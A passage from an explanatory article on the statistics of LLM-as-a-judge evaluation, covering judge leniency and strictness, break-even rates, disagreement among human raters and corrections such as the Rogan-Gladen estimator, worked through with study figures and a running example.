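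That figure should be compared with a baseline because the six human-rated rates are so similar. Guessing, without any judge, that each model's rate equals the average of the other five would be off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error, which would be more impressive if the models' rates differed more.

### Where judges are strict

Essay grading is the clearest counterexample. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam from 0 to 1,000. On average, 11 of the 12 scored below the human reference, and the judges ranged from 30 points above it (Llama 3.3) to 189 points below (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by correlation would not have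 revealed these differences.

The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual raters, so the human standard is uncertain. The result on English essays is firmer because two trained raters scored each of 1,400 essays and differed on average by about 1% of the scale. All 11 judges still available for that part gave lower scores than the raters, by 12% to 31% of the scale.

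A pass mark turns such scores into verdicts. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the Portuguese essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, while 1% failed on the human score but passed on Nova Lite's. Nova Lite's pass rate was therefore 55 percentage points lower than the human rate.

Judges can also disagree about the same items. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) checked 11,943 factual claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had attributed to YouTube videos. Three judges decided whether each video's transcript and description supported the claim. GPT-5.2 found between 12.2% and 18.7% of claims unsupported, depending on the subject area, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast found between 3.7% and 6.5%. Most of GPT-5.2's objections were that a claim overstated its source, a fault the other two judges reported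 much less often.

GPT-5.2 was somewhat stricter than the human annotators. On 102 claims labelled by one annotator, it rejected 12 that the annotator accepted and accepted six that the annotator rejected. On 101 claims labelled by another, the counts were five and one.

On human-rights questions, some LLM judges were stricter than human experts and others were more permissive. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) asked four chatbots 1,124 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and experts decided whether each answer was consistent with it. Of 3,356 answers that the experts labelled as clearly aligned or misaligned, they accepted 67.3%. GPT-4o-mini, which the paper calls ChatGPT, accepted 63.1%, with 252 false rejections and 112 false acceptances. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 67.4% and Grok 4.1 Fast 69.5%. The safety filter of Fanar, a Qatari model, refused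 about a third of the answers. Fanar accepted 94% of the answers it did judge, while the experts accepted 81% of those same answers.

A model can be lenient on one task and strict on another, so researchers can't assume that leniency found on one task will carry over to a different one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of the 12 essay judges, but on computer tasks its judgments would have put the success rate at 53%, compared with 43% from humans.

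### A low bar or a poor eye

A judge may accept too many items because its threshold for accepting them is low, even if it ranks them well, or because it can hardly tell good items from bad. Both problems can produce the same acceptance total, but they need different remedies.

Suppose a judge internally scores each item from 1 to 5 and accepts any item at or above a cutoff of 3. Judge A below is the judge from the running example, and Judge B is a worse judge of the same 200 items.

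| Score | A: humans accept | A: humans reject | B: humans accept | B: humans reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72 | 4 | 42 | 22 |
| 4 | 30 | 12 | 30 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 120 | 80 |

Both judges accept 146 items, which gives a rate of 0.73. But A accepts 95% of the good items and 40% of the bad ones, while B accepts 80% of the good and 63% of the bad.

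The AUC is a common measure of how well a judge ranks items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a judge that scores at random has 0.5. Judge A has an AUC of 0.89, and judge B has 0.60.

Raising the cutoff to 4 brings both judges' totals closer to the human count of 120. Judge A then accepts 118 items, of which humans accept 102. Judge B accepts 108, of which humans accept only 72, or 67%, compared with the 60% expected from picking items at random. The higher cutoff has therefore not made B's verdicts much better, even though its total is closer to the human count.

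The formulas for the break-even rate $\theta^*$ combine into one expression that separates these influences:

$$p - \theta = (1 - J)(\theta^* - \theta).$$

The error in the judged rate is the true validity rate's distance from the break-even rate, multiplied by $1-J$. Moving the cutoff mainly changes the break-even rate, and therefore the direction of the error. How well the judge ranks items limits how large $J$ can be, and so how small the error can be for systems far from the break-even rate.

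Most studies publish only one sensitivity and one false-accept rate for each judge, which describe a single cutoff. With an extra assumption, these still give a rough idea of the AUC. If the scores of good and bad items follow two bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(s) - \Phi^{-1}(f)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Real scores won't follow this pattern exactly, but the estimates are good enough to separate a cutoff problem from a ranking problem.

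| Judge and items | Sensitivity | False-accept rate | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hard computer tasks | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Strictest judge, hard computer tasks | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Judge at 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, Python feedback | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python feedback | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, human rights | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, human rights | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

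The hard computer tasks are 284 runs that Sun and colleagues selected because annotators had mostly disagreed about them. Humans passed 30% of these runs. The published error rates imply that GPT-4o passed 85% and the strictest judge 25%, but neither judge distinguished successful runs from failed ones much better than chance. The strictest judge's pass rate is close to the human one because it rejects most runs and most of these runs had failed.

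In the Python study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had more than twice the specificity of most judges. But its estimated AUC matches that of a judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, so its higher specificity may come entirely from a stricter cutoff. On human rights, the strict and lenient judges both rank answers well and differ mainly in their cutoffs.

Borderline items show a judge's cutoff more directly, because neither verdict on them is clearly right. Raad and colleagues set aside 711 answers that the experts had called partially aligned and made the judges accept or reject each one. GPT-4o-mini rejected 62.3% of them, while Fanar accepted 90.8%. Adding examples to the prompt did not change the four judges' order of strictness.

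In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) build on this point to argue how judges should be compared. They edit scientific claims and check whether the judge's verdict changes. A good judge should change its verdict when an edit makes a claim go beyond its evidence, but not when an edit changes only the style. A judge that changes its verdict too easily will react to many important edits, but also to many harmless ones.

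Their proof uses two imaginary judges. The worse one can't tell important edits from harmless ones at any cutoff, because it reacts to both equally often. The better one has a small advantage at every cutoff. If the worse judge is set to react to 90% of all edits and the better judge to 10% of important ones, the worse judge catches nine times as many important edits, so comparing them at these cutoffs would favor the worse judge. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare judges over the whole range of cutoffs, or at cutoffs where the judges react equally often to harmless edits.

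A judge behind a commercial interface has no visible cutoff, but users can ask it for a graded score and apply their own. This method was tested on seven judges, at settings where each kept its verdict for at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the judges changed their verdict for only 32% of the edits that should have changed it. This suggests that weak discrimination is a problem and that adjusting the cutoff can't fully solve it.

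Sun and colleagues found signs of both problems when judges graded how efficiently an agent completed a task and how faithfully it followed the instruction. The judges ranked runs better than their grades suggested, which points to badly placed cutoffs. But the best AUC was only 0.67, so even perfect cutoffs would have left many errors.

### What stricter judging costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to be strict. Laddha and colleagues found that the effect of doing this depended on the model. Phi-4-mini, when allowed to reason at length, dropped from 87.6% accuracy to 75.7% because it began to reject correct answers. The accuracy of the two strongest judges, when giving one-word verdicts, changed by less than 0.3 points. Their leniency may still have changed, because accuracy stays the same when a prompt replaces false acceptances with an equal number of false rejections.

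The effect of adding examples to the prompt is similarly unpredictable. Raad and colleagues gave each judge two aligned and two misaligned answers, including a borderline case of each kind. Fanar's false-accept rate fell from 74% to 55%, and its false rejections rose from 0.9% of aligned answers to 2.7%, which is worthwhile for such a lenient judge. Its estimated AUC rose only from 0.89 to 0.90, so the examples seem mainly to have made it stricter rather than better at telling aligned answers from misaligned ones. The same examples made the other three judges accept slightly more answers.

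Asking for a score and choosing the cutoff gives the researcher more control. For judge A, the options are as follows.

| Lowest score accepted | Sensitivity | False-accept rate | Judged rate | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Moving from 3 to 4 removes 16 of the 32 false acceptances and adds 12 false rejections. Moving from 4 to 5 removes 12 more false acceptances but adds 30 false rejections.

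With a cutoff of 4, the judged rate on the calibration sample is 0.59, almost equal to the human-rated rate of 0.60. This match only puts the break-even rate close to that sample's own validity rate. For a better system, with a human-rated rate of 0.95, the stricter judge would report 0.82 and the original lenient judge 0.92, so the stricter cutoff makes the error more than four times as large. For every system with a human-rated rate between 0.57 and 0.89, the stricter judge would understate a rate that the lenient judge would overstate.

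Conversely, correcting a strict judge can make it too permissive. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how far each judge's scores were from the human ones, then shifted the scores by that amount. On other essays, the share of all essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. Its pass rate went from 55 percentage points too low to about 6 too high, and it still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. The shift removed most of the judge's average strictness but couldn't make it better at telling which essays deserved to pass.

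Taking a majority vote among several judges does little to correct leniency that they share. Sun and colleagues gained about one percentage point of accuracy over the best single judge from a majority of their top three, and Laddha and colleagues gained 0.06 points from their best panel of three. On 99% of runs in the computer-use study, at least one judge in the pool was right, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

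Unanimity is much stricter, since a single objection is enough to reject an item. If three judges like the one in the running example made their errors independently, all three would accept 86% of good items and only 6% of bad ones. But real judges make many of the same mistakes. In the Python study, if each of the 14 judges had independently missed three quarters of the invalid comments, about 2% of the invalid comments would have been missed by all 14. More than a quarter actually were, and no voting rule can catch those.

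The 14 judges unanimously accepted only 58% of the valid comments, so a unanimity rule would reject up to 42% of them. Some of that 42% is due to verdicts that were still missing after the repair. The experts accepted 92% of the labelled comments, and the table shows the share each rule would accept.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-accept rate | Judged rate | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
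| Judge at 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Reject on four objections out of 14 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Reject on any objection | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The best rule depends on the purpose. Someone filtering feedback before students see it might prefer unanimity, because it lets through the fewest bad comments and rejected comments are easy to replace. For reporting a validity rate, unanimity is the worst rule in the table, because its result is 37 points too low.

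### When two judges bracket the human-rated rate

If one judge is too strict and another too lenient, the human-rated rate lies between their judged rates. Using two such judges to bound the human rate is an attractive alternative to searching for a perfectly balanced one. This worked on the human-rights answers, where GPT-4o-mini accepted 63.1%, the experts 67.3% and Grok 69.5%.

Whether it works for another system depends on the two break-even rates. The strict judge's rate must be a floor and the lenient judge's a ceiling, which happens when

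$$\theta^*_{\text{strict}} \le \theta \le \theta^*_{\text{lenient}}.$$

GPT-4o-mini's break-even rate on the human-rights answers is 0.48 and Grok's is 0.75. If a chatbot's human-rated rate is between those values, it should fall between the two judged rates, as long as the judges' error rates stay the same. Below 0.48 both judged rates are too high, and above 0.75 both are too low.

Two of the four chatbots, ChatGPT and Fanar, fall outside that range. With borderline answers and refusals excluded, the experts accepted about 87% of ChatGPT's answers and 83% of Fanar's. At the pooled error rates, GPT-4o-mini would accept about 78% of ChatGPT's answers and Grok about 84%. Both figures are below 87%, so a researcher who trusted the bracket would place ChatGPT's rate too low. The bracket holds for the four chatbots combined because the experts accepted only 52% and 58% of the other two chatbots'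 answers.

Break-even rates can show, without new human labels, when a judge's rate can't serve as a ceiling. Grok's expected rate for ChatGPT is 84%, above its break-even rate of 75%, so Grok's rate can't serve as a ceiling there.

A researcher can also bracket systems with one judge by using two cutoffs. Reporting Judge A's rates at cutoffs of 4 and 3 brackets every system between 0.57 and 0.89. Cutoffs of 5 and 3 extend that range down to 0.11 but give a wider interval. For the system at 0.60, the interval grows from 0.59–0.73 to 0.38–0.73.

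Two judges can disagree and still both be more lenient, or both stricter, than the human raters, so their rates may not bracket the human rate. In the computer-use study, the interval between any two of the 24 lenient judges would miss the human rate on that set. Both judges need to be compared with human labels, and the labelled items have to include enough of those on which the judges disagree.

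Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello report that between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims are unsupported, depending on the judge's strictness and the subject area. This range is more informative than a single judge's figure, but their human labels don't fully establish that the human-rated rate lies between the judges' rates. They balanced the labelled samples about equally between claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and claims it had rejected. GPT-5.2 rejects roughly one in ten of the claims that Gemini accepts, so each sample probably contains only about five claims that Gemini accepts and GPT-5.2 rejects. A sample drawn mainly from such claims would show much more clearly whether GPT-5.2 is too strict, Gemini is too lenient, or both.

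## Which human raters set the standard

Every error rate so far depends on treating one set of human verdicts as correct. Other raters would have given different verdicts, which could make the same judge look strict instead of lenient. In a small medical study, for example, two clinicians independently rated the same answers and disagreed on a quarter of them.

### Four judges and two clinicians

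Afrasyab tested whether chatbots notice that they lack the information needed for safe medical advice. Four models each replied to 50 health conversations with the second half of the user's last message deleted. A reply was appropriate if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed uncertainty or asked a clarifying question, and inappropriate if it answered confidently as though nothing were missing. The same four models then judged all 200 replies.

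Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, each rated a sample of 50 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts or knowing which model wrote each reply. Clinician O accepted 52% of them, clinician G 70% and Afrasyab 54%. The judges accepted between 66% and 84%.

| Judge | Judged rate | Difference from clinician O | Difference from clinician G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | +0.32 (0.18 to 0.46) | +0.14 (0.04 to 0.26) |
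| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.80 | +0.28 (0.13 to 0.42) | +0.10 (−0.02 to 0.22) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.72 | +0.20 (0.06 to 0.35) | +0.02 (−0.13 to 0.18) |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.66 | +0.14 (0.02 to 0.27) | −0.04 (−0.18 to 0.09) |

All four judges are lenient by O's standard. By G's standard, only GPT-5.5 is clearly lenient, Gemini is about right, and Grok is if anything a little strict. G is also permissive compared with O. The totals imply that G accepted 11 replies that O rejected and rejected two that O accepted. G's excess over O is 18 points, which is larger than Grok's.

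Taking a majority of the three physicians doesn't remove the problem. The majority accepted 54% of the replies, but Afrasyab and O agreed on 47 of the 50, so the majority mostly matches O's verdicts. The two independent clinicians' verdicts give quite different standards depending on how they are combined. Both accepted 48% of the replies, and at least one accepted 74%. If one clinician's approval is enough, Grok and Gemini become strict judges. Some studies use a rule of this kind. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of how AI systems refine hypotheses, counts an error only if both annotators flag it.

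Afrasyab also tried several ways of combining the judges.

| Replies accepted by | Share accepted | False acceptances and rejections, clinician O | False acceptances and rejections, clinician G |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two judges | 0.82 | 16 and 1 | 9 and 3 |
| At least three judges | 0.70 | 12 and 3 | 7 and 7 |
| All four judges | 0.62 | 8 and 3 | 5 and 9 |

Requiring all the judges to accept a reply gives a validity rate ten points higher than O's and eight points lower than G's. Requiring three judges to accept gives the same total as G, but the rule disagrees with G on 14 of the 50 replies. Using a majority of the three judges from companies other than the one whose model wrote the reply produced the same numbers of errors as the three-judge rule. Against O, unanimity had a kappa of 0.56, and Grok alone had 0.55. Afrasyab treats the whole comparison as exploratory because the intervals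 overlap heavily.

Even a unanimous panel was no guarantee. All four judges accepted 31 replies, of which O accepted 74% and G 84%.

The clinicians' disagreement doesn't look like carelessness. Going by the published rates, G's higher total came entirely from the 38 replies to messages that the deletion had cut off mid-word. G accepted 26 of those replies and O accepted 16, while O accepted one more than G of the other 12. Afrasyab suggests that both may hold defensible policies, one that the model should ask before advising and the other that it should give conditional safety advice while admitting uncertainty. In one case, a question about cocaine broke off mid-word, and the model pointed this out, guessed the rest and answered confidently. The judge rejected the reply, but a clinician might reasonably accept it.

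The judges' leniency also depended on the items. Some of the shortened messages were still answerable, and others asked for rewriting or administrative help. The average judge was 29 points above the physicians' majority on the 28 replies where Afrasyab thought clinically relevant information was missing, but only three points above it on the eight replies to rewriting and administrative requests.

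Afrasyab concludes that the judged rates are optimistic compared with the clinicians' but should not be read "as universal 'upper bounds.'" The published counts support this caution. The majority accepted 27 replies and rejected 23. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of the 23 and rejected one of the 27, so its break-even rate, above which a judge's rate stops being a ceiling, is

$$\frac{16/23}{16/23 + 1/27} \approx 0.95.$$

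The other judges have lower break-even rates, and the rates depend on whose verdicts count.

| Judge | False acceptances and rejections, majority | Break-even, majority | Break-even, clinician O | Break-even, clinician G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 and 3 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 and 3 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

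Grok accepted 90% of Claude Opus 4.8's replies, well above 75%. So although Grok was 12 points too lenient on the sample, 90% probably isn't an upper limit on the share the physicians would accept.

Afrasyab's paper doesn't include these break-even rates, and they are based on very few items. Grok falsely rejected four of the 27 accepted replies, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.96. At 0.96, its break-even rate would be 0.91, and the 90% could be a ceiling after all.

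### Different panels and different instructions

Raters who agree with each other may still be measuring the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had scored the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average of three experts, depending on which quality they were scoring, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the average of five crowdworkers. Yet each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The crowdworkers' scores depended partly on the source article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary.

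As the judge grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. These correlations don't measure leniency, but a researcher who turned the scores into verdicts and calibrated the judge on the crowdworkers would probably find a Youden's J near 0, and might discard a judge that the experts would have found useful.

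People and judges may also be following different instructions. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) looked at how three papers asked language models to score fluency on the same summaries. The original human raters used a five-point scale and a definition based on grammar and well-written sentences. One paper gave its judge a three-point scale and a new definition, and another gave no definition at all. If such a judge accepts more summaries than people do, the wording of the task could be the reason.

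### When the raters make mistakes

Tired or over-strict raters reject valid items, which makes an accurate judge look lenient. When raters miss flaws, a judge that misses the same flaws appears to be right.

If the raters' own error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them. Let $v$ be the share of items that really are valid. The raters accept a share $s_H$ of the valid items and $f_H$ of the invalid ones, and the judge accepts $s$ and $f$. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) assumes that, among valid items and among invalid items, the judge's verdict is independent of the raters'. The share of items that both accept is then

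$$s_H\,s\,v + f_H\,f\,(1-v),$$

and the share that only the judge accepts is

$$(1-s_H)\,s\,v + (1-f_H)\,f\,(1-v).$$

In the running example, these shares are 0.57 and 0.16. The human-rated rate of 0.60 equals $s_H v + f_H(1-v)$, which we can solve for $v$. The two expressions then give $s$ and $f$.

| Raters' errors | Truly valid | Judge's excess | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's false-accept rate |
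|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | +0.13 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Reject 15% of valid items | 0.71 | +0.02 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Accept 10% of invalid items | 0.56 | +0.17 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

Moderately over-strict raters could therefore account for nearly all of the judge's apparent leniency.

The independence assumption is doubtful when a flaw is subtle, because people and judges may both miss it. If 20 of the 114 items that both accept were flawed and every other human verdict was right, only 100 of the 200 items would be valid. The judge's validity rate would then be 23 points too high instead of 13, but the 2×2 table would be the same.

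Human raters miss many flaws in long, fluent text. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had annotators (medical professionals, students and AI researchers) look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. GPT-5 checked the same answers. Medical experts then reviewed 834 passages, nearly all of which had caused disagreement among the annotators or between an annotator and GPT-5. On average the annotators had found no error in 83% of these passages, GPT-5 in 29% and the experts in 16%. A researcher who relied on the annotators would therefore call GPT-5 far too strict, when it was 13 percentage points more lenient than the experts.

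These percentages don't apply to the chatbots' answers in general. Almost half of the passages were in the pool because only GPT-5 had flagged them, and the pool excluded most unflagged passages. The experts also read the earlier objections before deciding, which may have made them more likely to find an error. Where two experts reviewed the same passage, they disagreed 19% of the time.

A reference can also be wrong because it applies a narrower standard than the judge. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted a false claim in source passages and had models answer questions from the altered text. Judges then compared each answer with the original passages and flagged any factual error. The reference label, which came from GPT-5.4 rather than people, recorded only whether the answer repeated the planted claim. A judge that flagged an answer without that claim therefore seemed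 to raise a false alarm.

A human reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and found none genuine. In 22 cases the answer contained a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. The judges had looked too strict because the reference ignored most kinds of error. Only one person reviewed the cases, and the sample was targeted. Even with none found in 25 cases, the true share of genuine false alarms could be as high as about 12%. A similarly narrow human check, such as looking only at whether the final answer is correct, would make a thorough judge look strict and could hide real leniency.

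### Items that reasonably admit two verdicts

Sometimes neither verdict is a mistake, because a single rater could defend either one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies such items and proposes asking raters for a response set, meaning every verdict that could reasonably apply. For a yes-or-no question, the response set is "valid", "invalid" or both. Whoever uses the ratings can then decide how to count the items marked both ways.

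Forcing raters to choose one verdict loses this information. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can't be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when both verdicts seem reasonable. Suppose that in the running example the raters would also have allowed "valid" for 24 of the 80 items they rejected, and "invalid" for 20 of the 120 they accepted. The human-rated rate would be 0.72 if all these items count as valid and 0.50 if none do. The judge's excess would therefore be one point or 23 points, depending on how the items are counted, even though the raters' opinions are the same.

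Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks and asked each model for both kinds of answer. The models resolved doubtful items very differently. When a model called a summary not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have allowed "fluent" ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced human choices could therefore select a poor one. On one fluency task, the chosen judge misestimated the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the best available judge. On a toxicity task, the judge that ranked first on forced choices was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small, which ranked seventh of eight.

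The human ratings in this experiment were partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed how often people would have allowed a second verdict, and varied that assumption. The clearest remedy, which doesn't depend on the simulation, is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters when to use it. If forced ratings already exist, having people rate about 100 items both ways recovered most of the benefit in these tests. A written rule on whether conditional advice is acceptable might have settled much of the clinicians' disagreement.

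### Whether a judge can replace one rater

If people disagree this much, it may seem fairer to ask whether the judge is as good as another human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for this, which needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and the omitted annotator match the remaining annotators on each item. It then calculates the share of items on which each does at least as well as the other. The judge beats that annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts. A judge that beats at least half of the annotators passes. On nine of ten datasets, at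 least one of six models passed with some form of prompt.

Passing the test doesn't show that the judged rate is right, or whether it is too high or too low, because the test counts false acceptances and false rejections equally. The running example's judge disagrees with the human reference on 19% of items. If each annotator also disagreed with the others on about 19% of items, but equally in both directions, the judge would very probably pass even though its rate would still be 13 points too high.

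The clinician study has the same pattern. The two clinicians, O and G, agreed on 37 of 50 replies, while Grok agreed with O on 39 and GPT-5.5 agreed with G on 39. By agreement alone, each model is as good a substitute for that clinician as the other clinician is, but GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the replies and neither clinician accepted more than 70%.

Comparisons with pooled human labels can also make a judge look better than it is where raters disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that judges often appear to match or beat people on such labels, but that people outperform the judges on all three of its benchmarks when the human baseline is matched.

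### Estimating everyone's errors at once

Another approach, the latent-class model, does not assume that any rater is correct. It assumes that each item has an unknown true label and that each rater, human or machine, has an unknown sensitivity and false-accept rate. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known version in 1979. Their method starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's errors. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to raters that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

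With three raters, there are seven unknowns, which are the validity rate and two error rates for each rater. Three yes-or-no verdicts have eight possible patterns, whose shares sum to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests can be enough if researchers use both on two populations with different rates of disease. There are then six unknowns, and each population's 2×2 table provides three independent numbers. Here the two tests could be the judge and a human rater, and the populations could be the outputs of a weak and a strong system. Each rater's error rates would need to be the same on both systems.

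Both methods normally assume that raters' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. If they aren't, the results can be badly misleading. For example, counting a lenient judge twice can make the human raters look too strict. Suppose a researcher runs the example's judge twice, gets identical verdicts, and enters both runs and the human verdicts as three raters. Apart from swapping the names of the two classes, only one solution fits the data exactly. In that solution, the judge is perfect, the validity rate is 0.73, and the humans wrongly reject 22% of valid items.

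Real repeated verdicts are nearly this bad. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models, with ten verdicts on each item under each of three prompts. If any two verdicts on an item have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ verdicts are worth only

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the part of the data with balanced labels, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Across 42 settings, the independence model's 95% intervals for the false-accept rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. The model also underestimated the judges' total error every time. Adding a parameter for the correlation raised coverage to 90% on the balanced data, but that fix is for repeated verdicts from one judge.

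Using different judges has limited benefit because they often make the same errors. On the riddles in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and together they accepted 9% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. *AGORA* (2026) separately objects that the Dawid–Skene model is misspecified when quality is a matter of degree, as it often is for essays and summaries.

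A panel of judges can't establish the validity rate without independence or some outside calibration. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that any rate from 0 to 1 then fits the verdicts equally well, since the verdicts might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that valid items get at least as many acceptances as invalid ones doesn't narrow the range, because the verdicts could still be unrelated to the truth. With a reliable minimum for the judge's sensitivity, which has to come from outside the panel, the validity rate is at most the judged rate divided by that minimum.

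### Which upper bound each reference supports

Some references can support only an upper bound on the share of items the same raters would accept, which is a weaker claim than an upper bound on the share that are actually valid.

| Reference | Ceiling on what the same raters would accept | Ceiling on the truly valid share |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, or a panel with a fixed voting rule | Yes, below the break-even rate for that reference | Only if the reference doesn't understate validity |
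| Expert review of disputed items only | No, because the undisputed items are missing | No, for the same reason |
| Response sets | Yes, separately for each way of counting two-verdict items | Only once someone has chosen a way to count them |
| Passing the alternative annotator test | No, because the test ignores direction | No |
| Latent-class model with no trusted labels | No, because it estimates a truth that no particular rater need share | Only if its assumptions about shared errors hold |

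If human raters mostly err by missing flaws, the truly valid share is below the human-rated rate. A judged rate above the human-rated rate is then still a ceiling on the true share, though the judge is more lenient than the comparison with human raters suggests. If raters are too strict, the true share may be higher than both rates, and the judged rate would not be a ceiling. A researcher who wants to defend the stronger claim, that the judged rate is a ceiling, should therefore look most closely at the items that the judge accepted and the people rejected.

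Sampling error remains whichever of these references is used. Having more raters per item makes the standard clearer, but the margin of error around the judged rate narrows only with more items.

When the standard is in dispute, the safest comparison is with the most lenient reference that a reasonable person could defend. For the 50 medical replies, that might be acceptance by at least one of the two clinicians, or 74%. GPT-5.5 accepted five more replies than that, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted three more. Gemini and Grok accepted fewer, so their rates aren't a ceiling by that standard, even for these 50 replies.

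## Correcting the rate with a human-labelled sample

Once researchers have chosen a human reference, they can use the labels that revealed the judge's leniency to help correct the judged rate. Suppose the 200 items in the running example are a random sample from a large pool. The judge rates another 1,000 items from the same pool and accepts 730. No person has rated these test items, and the goal is to estimate what share of the pool people would accept.

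The 200 human labels alone give an estimate of 0.60, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07. A correction that uses the judge is therefore useful only if it reduces that margin, or if it still works when the labels come from a different set of items.

### Working backwards from the judged rate

The oldest correction comes from medical screening. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave an adjustment. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by solving the linear relation between the judged and human-rated rates for $\theta$:

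$$\hat\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, the judge would accept 40% of items if none were valid and 95% if all were. Its actual acceptance rate of 73% is 33 points above the lower figure, and the two figures are 55 points apart, so the corrected rate is 33/55, or 60%.

All three inputs are estimates. With $n$ test items, and with $m_1$ calibration items that humans accepted and $m_0$ that they rejected, the approximate variance is

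$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

The three terms in the bracket are 0.000197, 0.000480 and 0.000143. They add up to 0.00082, and dividing by $0.55^2$ gives 0.0027. The standard error is therefore 0.052 and the 95% margin is 0.10, which is wider than the margin from the human labels alone.

More than half of this variance comes from the false-accept rate, because human raters rejected only 80 calibration items. Running the judge on more test items doesn't help much, since the margin would be 0.09 even with an unlimited number of them.

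The factor $1/J^2$ makes the corrected rate imprecise when $J$ is small. It multiplies the variance by 3.3 when $J$ is 0.55, by 25 when $J$ is 0.2 and by 100 when $J$ is 0.1.

### Intervals for the corrected rate

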